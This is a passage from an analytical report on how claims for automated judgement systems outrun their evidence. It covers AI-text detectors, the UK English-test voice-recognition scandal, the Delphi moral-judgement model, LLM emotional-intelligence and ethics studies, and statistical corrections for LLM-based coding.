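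It is also unclear how far the results apply to students who are non-native English speakers, for whom early detectors performed worst. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported separate results for them. *Style as a Confound* (2026) sets out a good way to check, by scoring papers by non-native speakers before and after a professional editor has improved the English. People wrote both versions, so a large change in the score would mean that the detector responds to fluency as well as to whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

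### New models, imitation and mixed writing

Detectors are more likely to miss AI text than to flag human text, particularly when the text comes from a new model or imitates a person's style. Epoch AI gave three LLMs from 2026 five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, as a student could easily do with five old essays. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, although all three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a simple instruction. Scientific writing was hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Google's Gemini.

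*SnapJudge* (2026) found a more serious weakness in mathematical text. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed, and only 11% of the proofs by GPT-6. The paper presents a rival detector, which itself caught only 27% of the GPT-6 proofs at first, and 65% after it was retrained with a little text from the new models. A detector's recall may therefore drop whenever a new model appears and recover once its developers retrain it. Language also affects recall. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram caught 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English.

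General-purpose LLMs may soon compete with specialised detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best closed models now match them, and that one of those models costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for the detector Pangram.

The results so far are mostly for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but much real writing is a mixture. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had LLMs polish human texts very lightly. After "extremely minor" edits by one small model, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts as AI and GPTZero flagged 65%. The paper counts these as false positives, which is right if the detector is meant to identify who wrote the text, but debatable if it is meant to detect whether a model was used at all.

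Pangram's makers have since added labels for mixed and AI-assisted text, and the software applies the AI-assisted label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. That helps, but the new labels can also be wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on university applications from before the release of ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram labelled very few of these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts were included. A university that punishes students for a "mixed" label therefore can't rely on the error rate measured for "AI" labels.

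### From authorship to misconduct

Even if a detector correctly finds that a model wrote a paragraph of a student's essay, the student may have had permission to use the model, may have declared it, or may have asked only for better grammar and received a rewritten paragraph. To find misconduct, the university also needs a rule that forbids what the student did and, if the charge is deceit, evidence that the student meant to hide it. The detector can't establish any of this because it scores only the text.

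*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an article in a French journal that contained passages openly credited to ChatGPT. Pangram classified the document as 93% human and wrongly labelled some of the credited passages as human with high confidence. One composite document is weak evidence about the overall error rate. But even if Pangram had labelled every passage correctly, this would not have shown that the author deceived anyone, because the article credited ChatGPT openly.

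Rules that allow some help are especially hard to enforce with a detector. *Policies Permitting LLM Use* reaches this conclusion about peer review, where some organisers let reviewers polish reports with an LLM but not generate them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) similarly argues that universities cannot use a single score to separate AI-generated prose from AI-assisted prose. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could allow for light assistance by setting a strict policy cap. This would work if edited essays scored clearly lower than generated ones. But the cap limits only the share of purely human texts that a detector flags, and the experiment with minor edits shows that the share of edited texts flagged can be far higher.

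The Australian Catholic University handled many such accusations. In October 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university disputed the total but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. Staff had asked some accused students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that the work was their own.

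The dismissals don't measure the detector's error rate. Some cases may have started with other evidence, and a university can dismiss a case for lack of proof without finding the student innocent. But the requests for search histories show how a flag can shift the burden of proof to the student. A student who writes in one sitting and keeps no drafts has little evidence to offer, even if the work is honest.

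### The voice on the recording

The British government shifted the burden in the same way, with much worse consequences, in a case unrelated to generated text. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast secretly filmed footage of fraud at two centres for the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which foreigners could take to qualify for a student visa. Stand-ins took the speaking test for the candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The American organisation behind the test, Educational Testing Service (ETS), then used voice recognition on its recordings to look for voices that appeared under more than one name.

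The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, describes what happened next. The software flagged 88% of some 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners checked each match and rejected 42% because of some doubt. ETS then reviewed the pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results. Of about 58,500 tests taken in the UK, it declared 33,663 (58%) invalid and 22,476 (39%) questionable, and cleared 2,222. ETS could classify a result as questionable just because the test centre had many invalid ones.

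The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, revoked the visas of people with invalid results. It did so for two years before asking an expert whether the method worked. Five civil servants had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none of them had expertise in voice recognition.

### Error rates from 1% to 30%

The experts' estimates of the error rate look wildly inconsistent, partly because they describe different steps. In 2015 an expert hired by the National Union of Students estimated that the software could be wrong about 1% to 20% of recordings, and human listeners about up to 30%. According to the National Audit Office, he suggested that up to 2,000 people might have been misclassified. One gets about this number by multiplying the two worst cases:

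33,663 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 2,020

This calculation assumes that listeners are no more likely to make mistakes on the recordings that mislead the software than on others. If two similar voices confuse both the listeners and the software, the number could be higher.

In 2016 the Home Office's expert estimated that the whole process had wrongly accused well under 1% of people, or fewer than about 350. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot for a different ETS test, and argued that the listeners' strictness would have reduced it much further. But the listeners rejected 42% of the software's matches. If the software was nearly always right, they discarded thousands of correct matches, which is possible because they were supposed to reject any doubtful match. The software may instead have made far more errors on these recordings than in the pilot. The students' expert said that half of the few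 recordings he had heard were not good enough for voice recognition.

Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed. ETS could have checked the listeners' performance by mixing in recordings of people whose identity was certain and counting how many were marked invalid, but it ran no pilot or control group for this test.

There is strong evidence that many people did cheat. Of the invalid speaking tests, 92% had scores that indicated fluent English, compared with 28% of the cleared ones, and courts convicted 25 people involved in organising the fraud. This evidence supports a claim about the group, but it can't show which people in it were innocent. The National Audit Office also found about 100 invalid speaking tests with scores too low for a student visa, which would be odd if hired stand-ins had taken them. The Home Office had not investigated these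 tests.

Even a perfect voice match shows only that the same voice occurs in several tests. The Home Office also had to know that the file belonged to the accused candidate, and criminals ran some of the centres that handled the files. When experts examined the evidence in 2016, the audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. Some students obtained their recordings and heard a stranger, which could mean that they had used a stand-in or that somebody had attached the wrong file to their name. One student had bank records placing him in London on the day he had supposedly taken the test in Leicester. Officials told him that this proved nothing, because a stand-in could have gone for him.

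### Appeals and the 2026 ruling

By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though not all because of the accusation. Some had been allowed to appeal only from abroad, which the courts later found inadequate. People with invalid or questionable results had won about 3,700 appeals and lost about 5,600. The error rate can't be worked out from these figures either, because many appeals were decided on other grounds, such as the right to family life. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals that it lost. In 17% of those, the person had proved their innocence, and in 57% the Home Office had not proved cheating.

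PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee condemned the Home Office for acting without checking that its evidence was reliable. EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* reports that a separate parliamentary group called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe".

The immigration courts, by contrast, have come to trust the evidence more. In 2016 judges thought it only just sufficient to require an answer from the accused, but in *DK and RK* (2022) the Upper Tribunal found it amply sufficient. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service ETS casework instructions* quote the tribunal as calling the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" in identifying a test entry as the product of a repeated voice. In 2024 the Upper Tribunal again upheld the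 integrity of the process. These rulings carry weight because the judges considered far more evidence than either of the early experts had. But they came years after the visa decisions, and nobody measured the error rate at the time, so the rulings can't tell us what it was.

People who had cleared their names sought damages. In February 2024 the Home Office said it was "too soon" for a streamlined compensation scheme, according to The PIE News' *TOEIC scandal* (2024). When some people sued, it repeated the accusation of fraud in its defence. Blackstone Chambers (2026), whose barristers were involved in the case, reports that on 10 June 2026 the High Court ruled that the department could not repeat the accusation against two claimants whose innocence a tribunal had already accepted. Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* (2026), also from the claimants' side,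 explains that the department had chosen not to appeal against the tribunal decisions. A third claimant failed because no judge had ever found him innocent. The Home Office had granted him permission to stay the day before his tribunal hearing was due, so it never took place.

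## Large language models as judges of moral and social questions

Whether a student took her own language test is a question of fact, even if nobody can now recover the answer, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether an action was wrong. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle put a program called Delphi online. It gave a moral verdict on any situation a visitor typed in, such as "it's good" for helping a friend and "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. AI2's newsletter *December 2021* (2021) presented Delphi as "a first step toward machine morality".

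### A moral textbook

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained their model Delphi on a "moral textbook" of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations, assembled from existing datasets. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, traced much of the material to a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, supplied the judgements. Where the datasets record who these workers were, most were white and American.

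People made only some of the 1.7 million judgements, and software generated the rest from those. For example, it used the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce another statement, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no".

Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time" on unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. The word "correct" makes agreement with raters sound like moral knowledge. In their later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they explain that three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority's opinion counted. The 92.8% therefore shows how often Delphi's answers seemed reasonable to crowdworkers much like those who had labelled the training data. Plausibility is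 also a fairly low bar, since a rater might accept both "it's rude" and "it's understandable" as verdicts on ignoring a friend's call after a fight.

The comparison with GPT-3 is also weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models lack moral sense and need explicit teaching. But GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its instructions included at most 30 examples. So few examples can show a model what kind of answer the raters expect, but they can hardly teach it ethics. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data and 93.2% with all of it, so the other 99.9% of the data added only about six percentage points.

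Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) use an example from mathematics in *Discerning What Matters* to explain the difference between predicting judgements and making them well. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Some journalists missed this distinction. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* called a program ethical because it agreed with raters. It also called the situations it judged dilemmas, although many were as simple as mowing the lawn.

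### Mashed potatoes and human rights

Visitors to Delphi soon found embarrassing verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, reports that people easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi labelled mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children immoral, spending $15 million on their Christmas presents okay, and spending $15 billion on them wasteful. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* adds that Delphi rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. AI2 added a disclaimer within days and later made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything. It also removed the function that compared two actions.

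These examples can't establish an error rate, because the public sent Delphi more than four million queries and many visitors were trying to make it fail. Jiang and colleagues ran a more systematic test by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with roughly 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class.

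When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the share fell to 0.2% and most of the apparent bias disappeared. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been answers to a factual question, since many poor people cannot exercise the right in practice. The researchers then had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public. Training a new version on the corrections roughly halved both figures.

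Delphi also applied American habits to other countries. Its verdict on eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

### Can an average be a moral judgement?

Talat and colleagues argue that more data and better training could not have fixed Delphi, and that any such model is "unsafe at any accuracy". Part of their case concerns the labels. Delphi's answer to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but has little to do with ethics. Its answer to drinking coffee was "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman. Jiang and colleagues reply that they included both moral rules and social conventions because recent psychology finds no coherent line between them. This fairly defends including social conventions such as rudeness, but it doesn't justify including health matters such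 as allergies.

Averaging people's judgements suits only some questions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, individual errors tend to cancel out, and the average comes close to the true weight. Moral questions have no measurable answer of this kind, and a majority can share a prejudice. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe are hostile to Roma people. A model trained on ratings from those places could agree with the raters almost perfectly and still endorse discrimination.

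They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think. A verdict such as "it's wrong" is a judgement about what people should do, whatever the developers intended. That is true of Delphi's answers, but not necessarily of every model trained on moral opinions. If 55% of raters call an action wrong, a program could report that figure, which would describe their opinions as a poll does. Delphi turned such splits into a flat verdict without saying whose opinion it was.

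The alternative to training a model on a crowd's judgements is to train it on an expert's. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from the decisions of one medical ethicist. It needed a definite answer to every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. But its users could know whose opinion they were getting. Talat and colleagues complain that nobody was answerable for Delphi's verdicts, because no single rater held all the views that the model combined.

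Jiang and colleagues considerably changed how they presented Delphi. They credited it with "strong moral reasoning capabilities" in the first version of their paper, which Talat and colleagues quote, and wrote almost entirely from the perspective of computer science. The philosopher Regina Rini joined them for the revised version, a journal article. It describes Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of American participants, acknowledges that most raters were educated and white, and concludes that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide". But the article still calls the training data a textbook and describes what models lack as moral sense.

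The article also defends its approach by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in the patterns of many people's judgements, and he later added that principles must sometimes correct the judgements. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that partly follows this method by checking its learned verdicts against ten rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Its accuracy rose by 3.7 points on queries designed to make it fail, but fell by 2.0 points on the original test. The rules make the program less dependent on its raters' prejudices, but somebody still had to choose Gert's rules over another philosopher's.

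Delphi had a more modest success as a component of other software. When researchers used it to choose among possible sentences for a short story, readers found the results kinder and fairer, and the writing no worse. This supports using Delphi to choose sentences, which doesn't require it to have moral authority.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Many of the doubts about Delphi no longer apply to current LLMs. In 2022, Talat and colleagues had reason to question whether any model could cope with ambiguous language. Current LLMs can usually work out what a pronoun refers to, give reasons for an answer and ask for missing information. They also do well on tests that psychologists designed for people. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reported one such result, and a larger study followed in 2025.

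In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five multiple-choice tests to six LLMs, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the results with the average scores of the people, mostly students, on whom the tests were originally tried out.

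| The test asks | Basis of the answer key | LLMs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action would help someone most | Experts' opinions | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion someone feels | A theory of what causes emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone feels | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| What you would think when upset at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
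| What you would do about a colleague's emotion | A theory of how to manage conflict | 75% | 45% |

On average the LLMs, which were models from 2024, scored 81% and the people 56%. The gap depends partly on which people are tested. When the researchers later gave the tests, two of them in short form, to 467 adults recruited online, the average was 62%, still far below the models' average.

The models' training data might have included the first three tests, since their questions are available online. But the questions of the fourth test, about coping at work, are protected by copyright, and the models had their largest lead there, at 30 points. Copyrighted questions can still leak, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that memorised answers don't explain most of the lead. The training data probably also included a great deal of psychology, which is a legitimate way to learn the subject.

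The tests may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. In one question, your boss complains about neglected work just after you have finished an important project, and you have to say what you would think. Someone may know that it would be healthier to remember the client's praise, but admit that they would brood about the unfair boss. Their answer reflects habit as well as knowledge. A model has no boss to brood about, so its answer shows only that it can pick the recommended thought.

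Schlegel and colleagues also cite research from outside the tests, in which people who know more about emotions seem warmer and more competent to others in conflicts at work. This doesn't mean the same is true of a model, and testing that would require conversations with real people. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than test questions, and they carefully conclude that the models' responses are "consistent with accurate knowledge" about emotions. But they also write that systems such as ChatGPT-4 can "reliably deliver maximal performance" in every interaction, which multiple-choice scores can't support.

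In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of the five tests. People's average scores were similar on the new tests (63%) and the originals (62%), but scores on some individual tests differed widely. On the test about helpful actions, scores rose from 69% on the original to 93% on the new version, while on the test about pairs of emotions they fell from 68% to 47%. Either the new emotion questions were harder or ChatGPT-4's answer key was sometimes wrong, and the scores alone can't show which. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using an LLM for a first draft and then testing the questions on people as usual.

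### The ethicist and the chatbot

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers ask people which advice they prefer. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his New York Times column. People recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions rated how useful the advice was. The abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), reports no significant difference in perceived value between Appiah's advice and the model's.

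Such a result doesn't prove the two were equally good, since a small study can miss a real difference. But it is some evidence that a language model can offer more than platitudes, because the raters included specialists and GPT-4 is now an old model. However, people rated how useful the advice seemed to them, and their trust can depend on more than its content. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* finds that trust also depends on whether people know where the advice came from.

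Appealing advice can also be inconsistent. The researcher Maier told PsyPost that people in another study had rated an LLM's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's, but that this doesn't make it sounder. Maier's team found that models' answers depend on which option the question presents as "yes". People don't show this "yes–no bias", but it appeared across different models, instructions and kinds of dilemma.

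To measure such a bias, one can ask many times whether to do something and whether to refrain from it. If "yes" to one question means "no" to the other, then

bias = share of "yes" to "Should I tell her?" + share of "yes" to "Should I keep it from her?" − 1

A consistent adviser scores 0, even if undecided. If a model answers "yes" to the first question 30% of the time and to the second 40%, its bias is −0.3, meaning it leans towards "no" whatever the proposal. Someone who asks only once would not notice the bias, and would receive a well-argued case for whichever answer the wording favoured.

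Consistency is a minimum requirement that doesn't depend on any theory of ethics. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* argues that a reliable adviser must give the same advice on the same issue, and finds that an early ChatGPT did not but still influenced its users. Advice can also change when the company updates the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two versions on two famous dilemmas and found that the newer one was more inclined to judge actions by their total consequences. As with Perspective's unannounced retraining, a user who asked about the same dilemma again after the update could get a different verdict.

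### Finding what matters in a new story

Published dilemmas are easier to answer because the writer has already picked out the morally important facts. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps. In their first experiment, six LLMs and a group of ordinary people read 12 published stories and had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without an answer key.

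No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five tasks, and most did better on some. Four of the six were better at identifying relevant features, and four at naming missing information. Talat and colleagues complained that Delphi judged situations from a few words without context, and models that can name missing information partly address this complaint.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. Three models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The other three were about level with them. Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but the effects are smaller than that suggests. They report each model's strength as a number, β, with ordinary people at 0. The chance that a rater prefers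 the model's answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

In the first experiment, the best model at finding features was GPT-4o, with a β of 0.33, so raters would prefer its answer to a person's 58% of the time. In the second, the worst was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a β of −0.35, so raters would prefer its answer 41% of the time. Both rates are close to 50%. The people also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer.

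The drop could mean that the models had seen the published stories in training, that they are worse at ignoring irrelevant details, or both. The second experiment changed too many things at once to tell which, but it is still a good reason not to rely on published dilemmas. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well find the relevant facts more reliably.

Professional moral philosophers also answered the new stories, and raters did not prefer their answers to those of ordinary people on any task. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help but untrained raters can't recognise the better answers. If the second explanation is right, a model could score well by writing what untrained readers find persuasive, and studies of this design would not distinguish persuasive answers from good ones.

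### Replacing human coders

Social scientists often need to know how common something is, such as contempt for opponents in political posts, across a large body of text. They used to pay assistants to read and label a sample, a task known as coding. LLMs can label far more texts at a much lower cost. They can also be more accurate than people, as they were when labelling most emotions in social media users' posts.

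Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, warn that researchers who use LLMs to grade text mostly treat the output as the truth. Small errors can then create a finding from nothing. Suppose that 10% of political posts were contemptuous in both 2015 and 2025, and that an LLM has a recall of 90% in both years. Its false positive rate is 5% for the older posts but 8% for the newer ones, because it misreads some recent slang. The share of posts it flags is

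flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

This gives 13.5% for 2015 and 16.2% for 2025, so the researcher would report that contempt had risen by a fifth. With 10,000 posts from each year, the difference would easily pass a test of statistical significance, and adding more posts would only make the false result look more certain.

Researchers' freedom to choose the instructions makes this worse. They must decide, for example, whether sarcasm counts as contempt and whether the model sees the whole thread. Different choices are defensible and may change the labels, just as new instructions greatly changed one model's score for rating emotions in faces. If there is no real effect and each set of instructions has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, a researcher who tries ten sets has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one such result,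 assuming the attempts are independent. The real chance is lower because the attempts use the same posts, but a reader who sees only the successful attempt can't correct for the others. Researchers can prevent this by committing to the instructions before they see any results.

Errors in the labels are easier to deal with, because a researcher can measure them. People code a small random sample, the LLM labels the same texts, and the comparison gives its recall and false positive rate. The researcher can then correct the flagged share, as in the estimate of fake reviews, but without assuming that the LLM is equally accurate on both kinds of text:

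true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For 2025 this gives (0.162 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 10%, and the false rise disappears. But if the researcher had measured the error rates only on 2015 posts and used them for both years, the corrected share for 2025 would still be 13.2%.

The judge's error rates are estimates, and the method of Feng and colleagues allows for this. It is designed to certify that a language model fails less often than a set limit, using another LLM to judge the answers. Suppose the limit is 25%. People check 200 answers and find 50 failures. The judge catches 45 of these and wrongly flags 15 of the 150 good answers. At those rates, the judge would flag 30% of all answers if exactly 25% were failures. But 200 answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy, so a tester who wants at most a 5% risk of approving a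 bad model needs a threshold below 30%. If the judge alone labels 10,000 further answers, the method approves the model only if the judge flags fewer than about 26.4% of them.

In this example, about 96% of the statistical uncertainty (variance) comes from the 200 answers that people checked. Checking another 200 by hand would therefore help, but having the LLM label a million more would hardly make a difference. Feng and colleagues also show that if the judge's quality is below a certain level, the tester does better to ignore it and use only the human labels.

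A rival method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and corrects the total directly:

corrected share = LLM's share in the large set + (coders' share − LLM's share) in the small set

If the LLM flags 16.2% of all posts, and in the small set it flags 16% while the coders flag 10%, the corrected share is 16.2% minus the 6-point difference, or 10.2%. Feng and colleagues concede that versions of this method often detect real differences better than theirs. They defend their own method because it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing a better judge.

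Both methods use human coders' labels to correct an LLM's results, so they treat those labels as the truth. That is reasonable for a clear category, such as whether a post mentions a tax. But people disagree about what counts as contempt, much as they do about toxicity. If two teams of coders define contempt differently, the same LLM output will yield two different corrected shares, and neither method can show which definition is right.

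## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, researchers, companies or government agencies claimed more for software than the evidence supported, though their reasons differed. The table has two rows for cheating because AI-text detectors and the British language test went wrong in different ways.

| Case | Claim | What the system measured | Main cause of the gap | Best independent result | What happened to the claim |
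|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | The score measures toxicity and, for many researchers, incivility or hate | How toxic raters would find a text on its own | A proxy stretched to cover other constructs | F1 of at most 0.33 for incivility in tweets by members of Congress | Researchers kept making it; the service ends on 31 December 2026 |
| Hate speech detection | Classifiers can reliably find hate speech | Resemblance to posts that raters had called hateful | A rare category, and test posts unlike ordinary ones | Average precision of 9.4% on a random day of Twitter | It survives in a new form: Meta says LLMs make fewer errors than its reviewers |
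| Visa screening | Software can predict who will contribute to society or commit crimes | Nothing, because nobody built the system | An undefined target and hardly any examples | None | ICE dropped the plan in 2018; officials have since described AI-assisted review of posts |
| Lie detection | Facial movements show whether a traveller is lying | The facial movements of 32 volunteers, 17 of them told to lie | A tiny test unlike a real border | None for the border system; about 74% for written lies, mostly in balanced collections | The project ended in 2019 without a field error rate |
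| Emotion and character from faces | A face reveals feelings, sexual orientation or criminality | Facial movements, or the look of a photograph | A weak proxy | People made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes | Microsoft and HireVue gave up emotion or face analysis; the EU banned some uses |
| AI-text detectors | Workado's detector is 98% accurate | Resemblance to AI-written research abstracts | A test on only one kind of text | A different detector, Pangram, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period with almost no AI text | The FTC barred Workado from repeating it without evidence; better detectors now reach such figures |
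| UK language test | Voice recognition shows who cheated | Whether one voice occurs under several names | A match treated as proof of guilt | None; experts' estimates of error ranged from under 1% to 30% | A tribunal accepted the method in 2022, eight years after the first visa decisions |
| LLMs as moral judges | Delphi gives the "correct" judgement 92.8% of the time | Whether crowdworkers found its answers plausible | A contested target | None for Delphi; LLMs from 2024 beat people by 81% to 56% on emotional intelligence tests | Delphi's makers now describe it as predicting American raters' judgements |

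Four of the eight rows have no independent error rate for the original system. ICE had no system to test, but the systems in the other three rows made judgements about real people or answered the public's questions.

### Four kinds of failure

Raji and colleagues derived their taxonomy of AI failures from a database of incidents to which journalists contribute. Of its more than 800 cases, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 that involved supposed AI, machine learning or data-driven software, and in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They tagged each incident with what had gone wrong and merged the tags into four classes:

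- Impossible tasks, where the data have no plausible connection with the target, or where the necessary data will never exist.
- Engineering failures, which include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features.
- Failures after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in ways its designers had not foreseen.
- Communication failures, when people overstate what a product can do or sell it for a job it can't reliably do.

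The sample contains only reported failures, so it can't show how often AI fails or which class is the most common.

ICE's plan fits the taxonomy well. Raji and colleagues call predictive policing practically impossible because accurate records of when and where crimes occur will never exist. There will also never be records of what people who were refused a visa would have done in the United States.

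Raji and colleagues class emotion recognition as conceptually impossible, like inferring criminality. That label fits emotion recognition from faces less well, because facial movements are weakly linked to emotions rather than unrelated to them.

They classify the British language test as a design failure because catching cheats took priority over protecting innocent people. They concede they can't be sure the voice recognition software was tuned this way, and human listeners did reject 42% of its matches. The case fits better under missing safety features, which include the lack of a working appeals process, because some of the accused could appeal only from abroad.

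The iBorderCtrl lie detector resembles one of their examples of bad implementation, a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before an outside test found its scores were poorly calibrated for other hospitals. Both programs needed more testing before anyone relied on them. But more testing might have shown that the lie detector could never work, which would move it to the category of impossible tasks.

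Perspective belongs in several classes. Its labels don't match its definition, which is a design failure. Measuring hate with its toxicity score seems to be a use its designers didn't foresee. But Jigsaw can hardly claim it didn't foresee the score being used to measure incivility, because it listed a study of incivility among its own research.

Facebook's proactive rate doesn't fit any of the classes. The class of communication failures covers false claims and unsuitable products, whereas the rate was true but easy to misread.

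### A task that stopped looking impossible

Raji and colleagues define an impossible task as one that no AI could ever do, and they admit that such arguments sometimes rest on "philosophical, controversial, or morally contested grounds". Sharma's *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) treats "Impossible AI" as a category that regulators should address, but takes its examples from other critics instead of defending each one. Sharma also reports that many people in research and industry see the weakness of emotion recognition as a problem that can be overcome.

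By late 2026, general-purpose models could detect AI text well, although in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own detector, a critic could have made a good case that this was impossible too. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether 72 such models could tell who had written a document and who had supplied its ideas, a person or an AI. Guessing would get both answers right 25% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, managed 27% and GPT-5.2, from 2025, managed 59%, while the best models of late 2026 reached 91%. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram Labs, but the company has no obvious reason to welcome the finding that cheaper general models match its detector.

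The paper also describes a dispute from May 2026, when people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. The writer was cleared of misconduct. The paper's conclusion that Granta was "just a few months early" is too generous. Earlier studies had found that general models did worse than trained detectors, and the success of newer models can't validate an older model's answer.

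Whether a classifier can do a task depends on whether what it is meant to detect leaves a trace in the input. AI authorship does leave traces in prose, although early detectors were poor at finding them. For other tasks, high error rates can't show whether the traces are missing or just too faint for current models to detect.

The answer is certain only when the input is identical. Suppose that many people send the message about killing a flatmate over the dishes, and that a share p of them mean it. A classifier that sees only those words has to give everyone the same answer, so

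highest possible accuracy for that message = max(p, 1 − p)

If one sender in 1,000 is serious, a classifier is most accurate when it always answers "joke". It is then right 99.9% of the time but misses every real threat. Only information about the sender could make higher accuracy possible.

### Which causes better models or data can cure

| Cause of the gap | Would a better model help? | Would better data help? |
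|---|---|---|
| The category is rare | Yes, if it gives far fewer false alarms | Yes, to measure the false alarms |
| The test sample is unlike the world | Partly | Yes, with a random sample from the place of use |
| The labels are doubtful | Hardly | Yes for facts, but not for differences of opinion |
| A proxy replaces the target | No, it predicts the proxy more accurately | Only if someone can record the target itself |
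| The target is undefined or contested | No | No |
| Someone rewords a score as a verdict | No | No |

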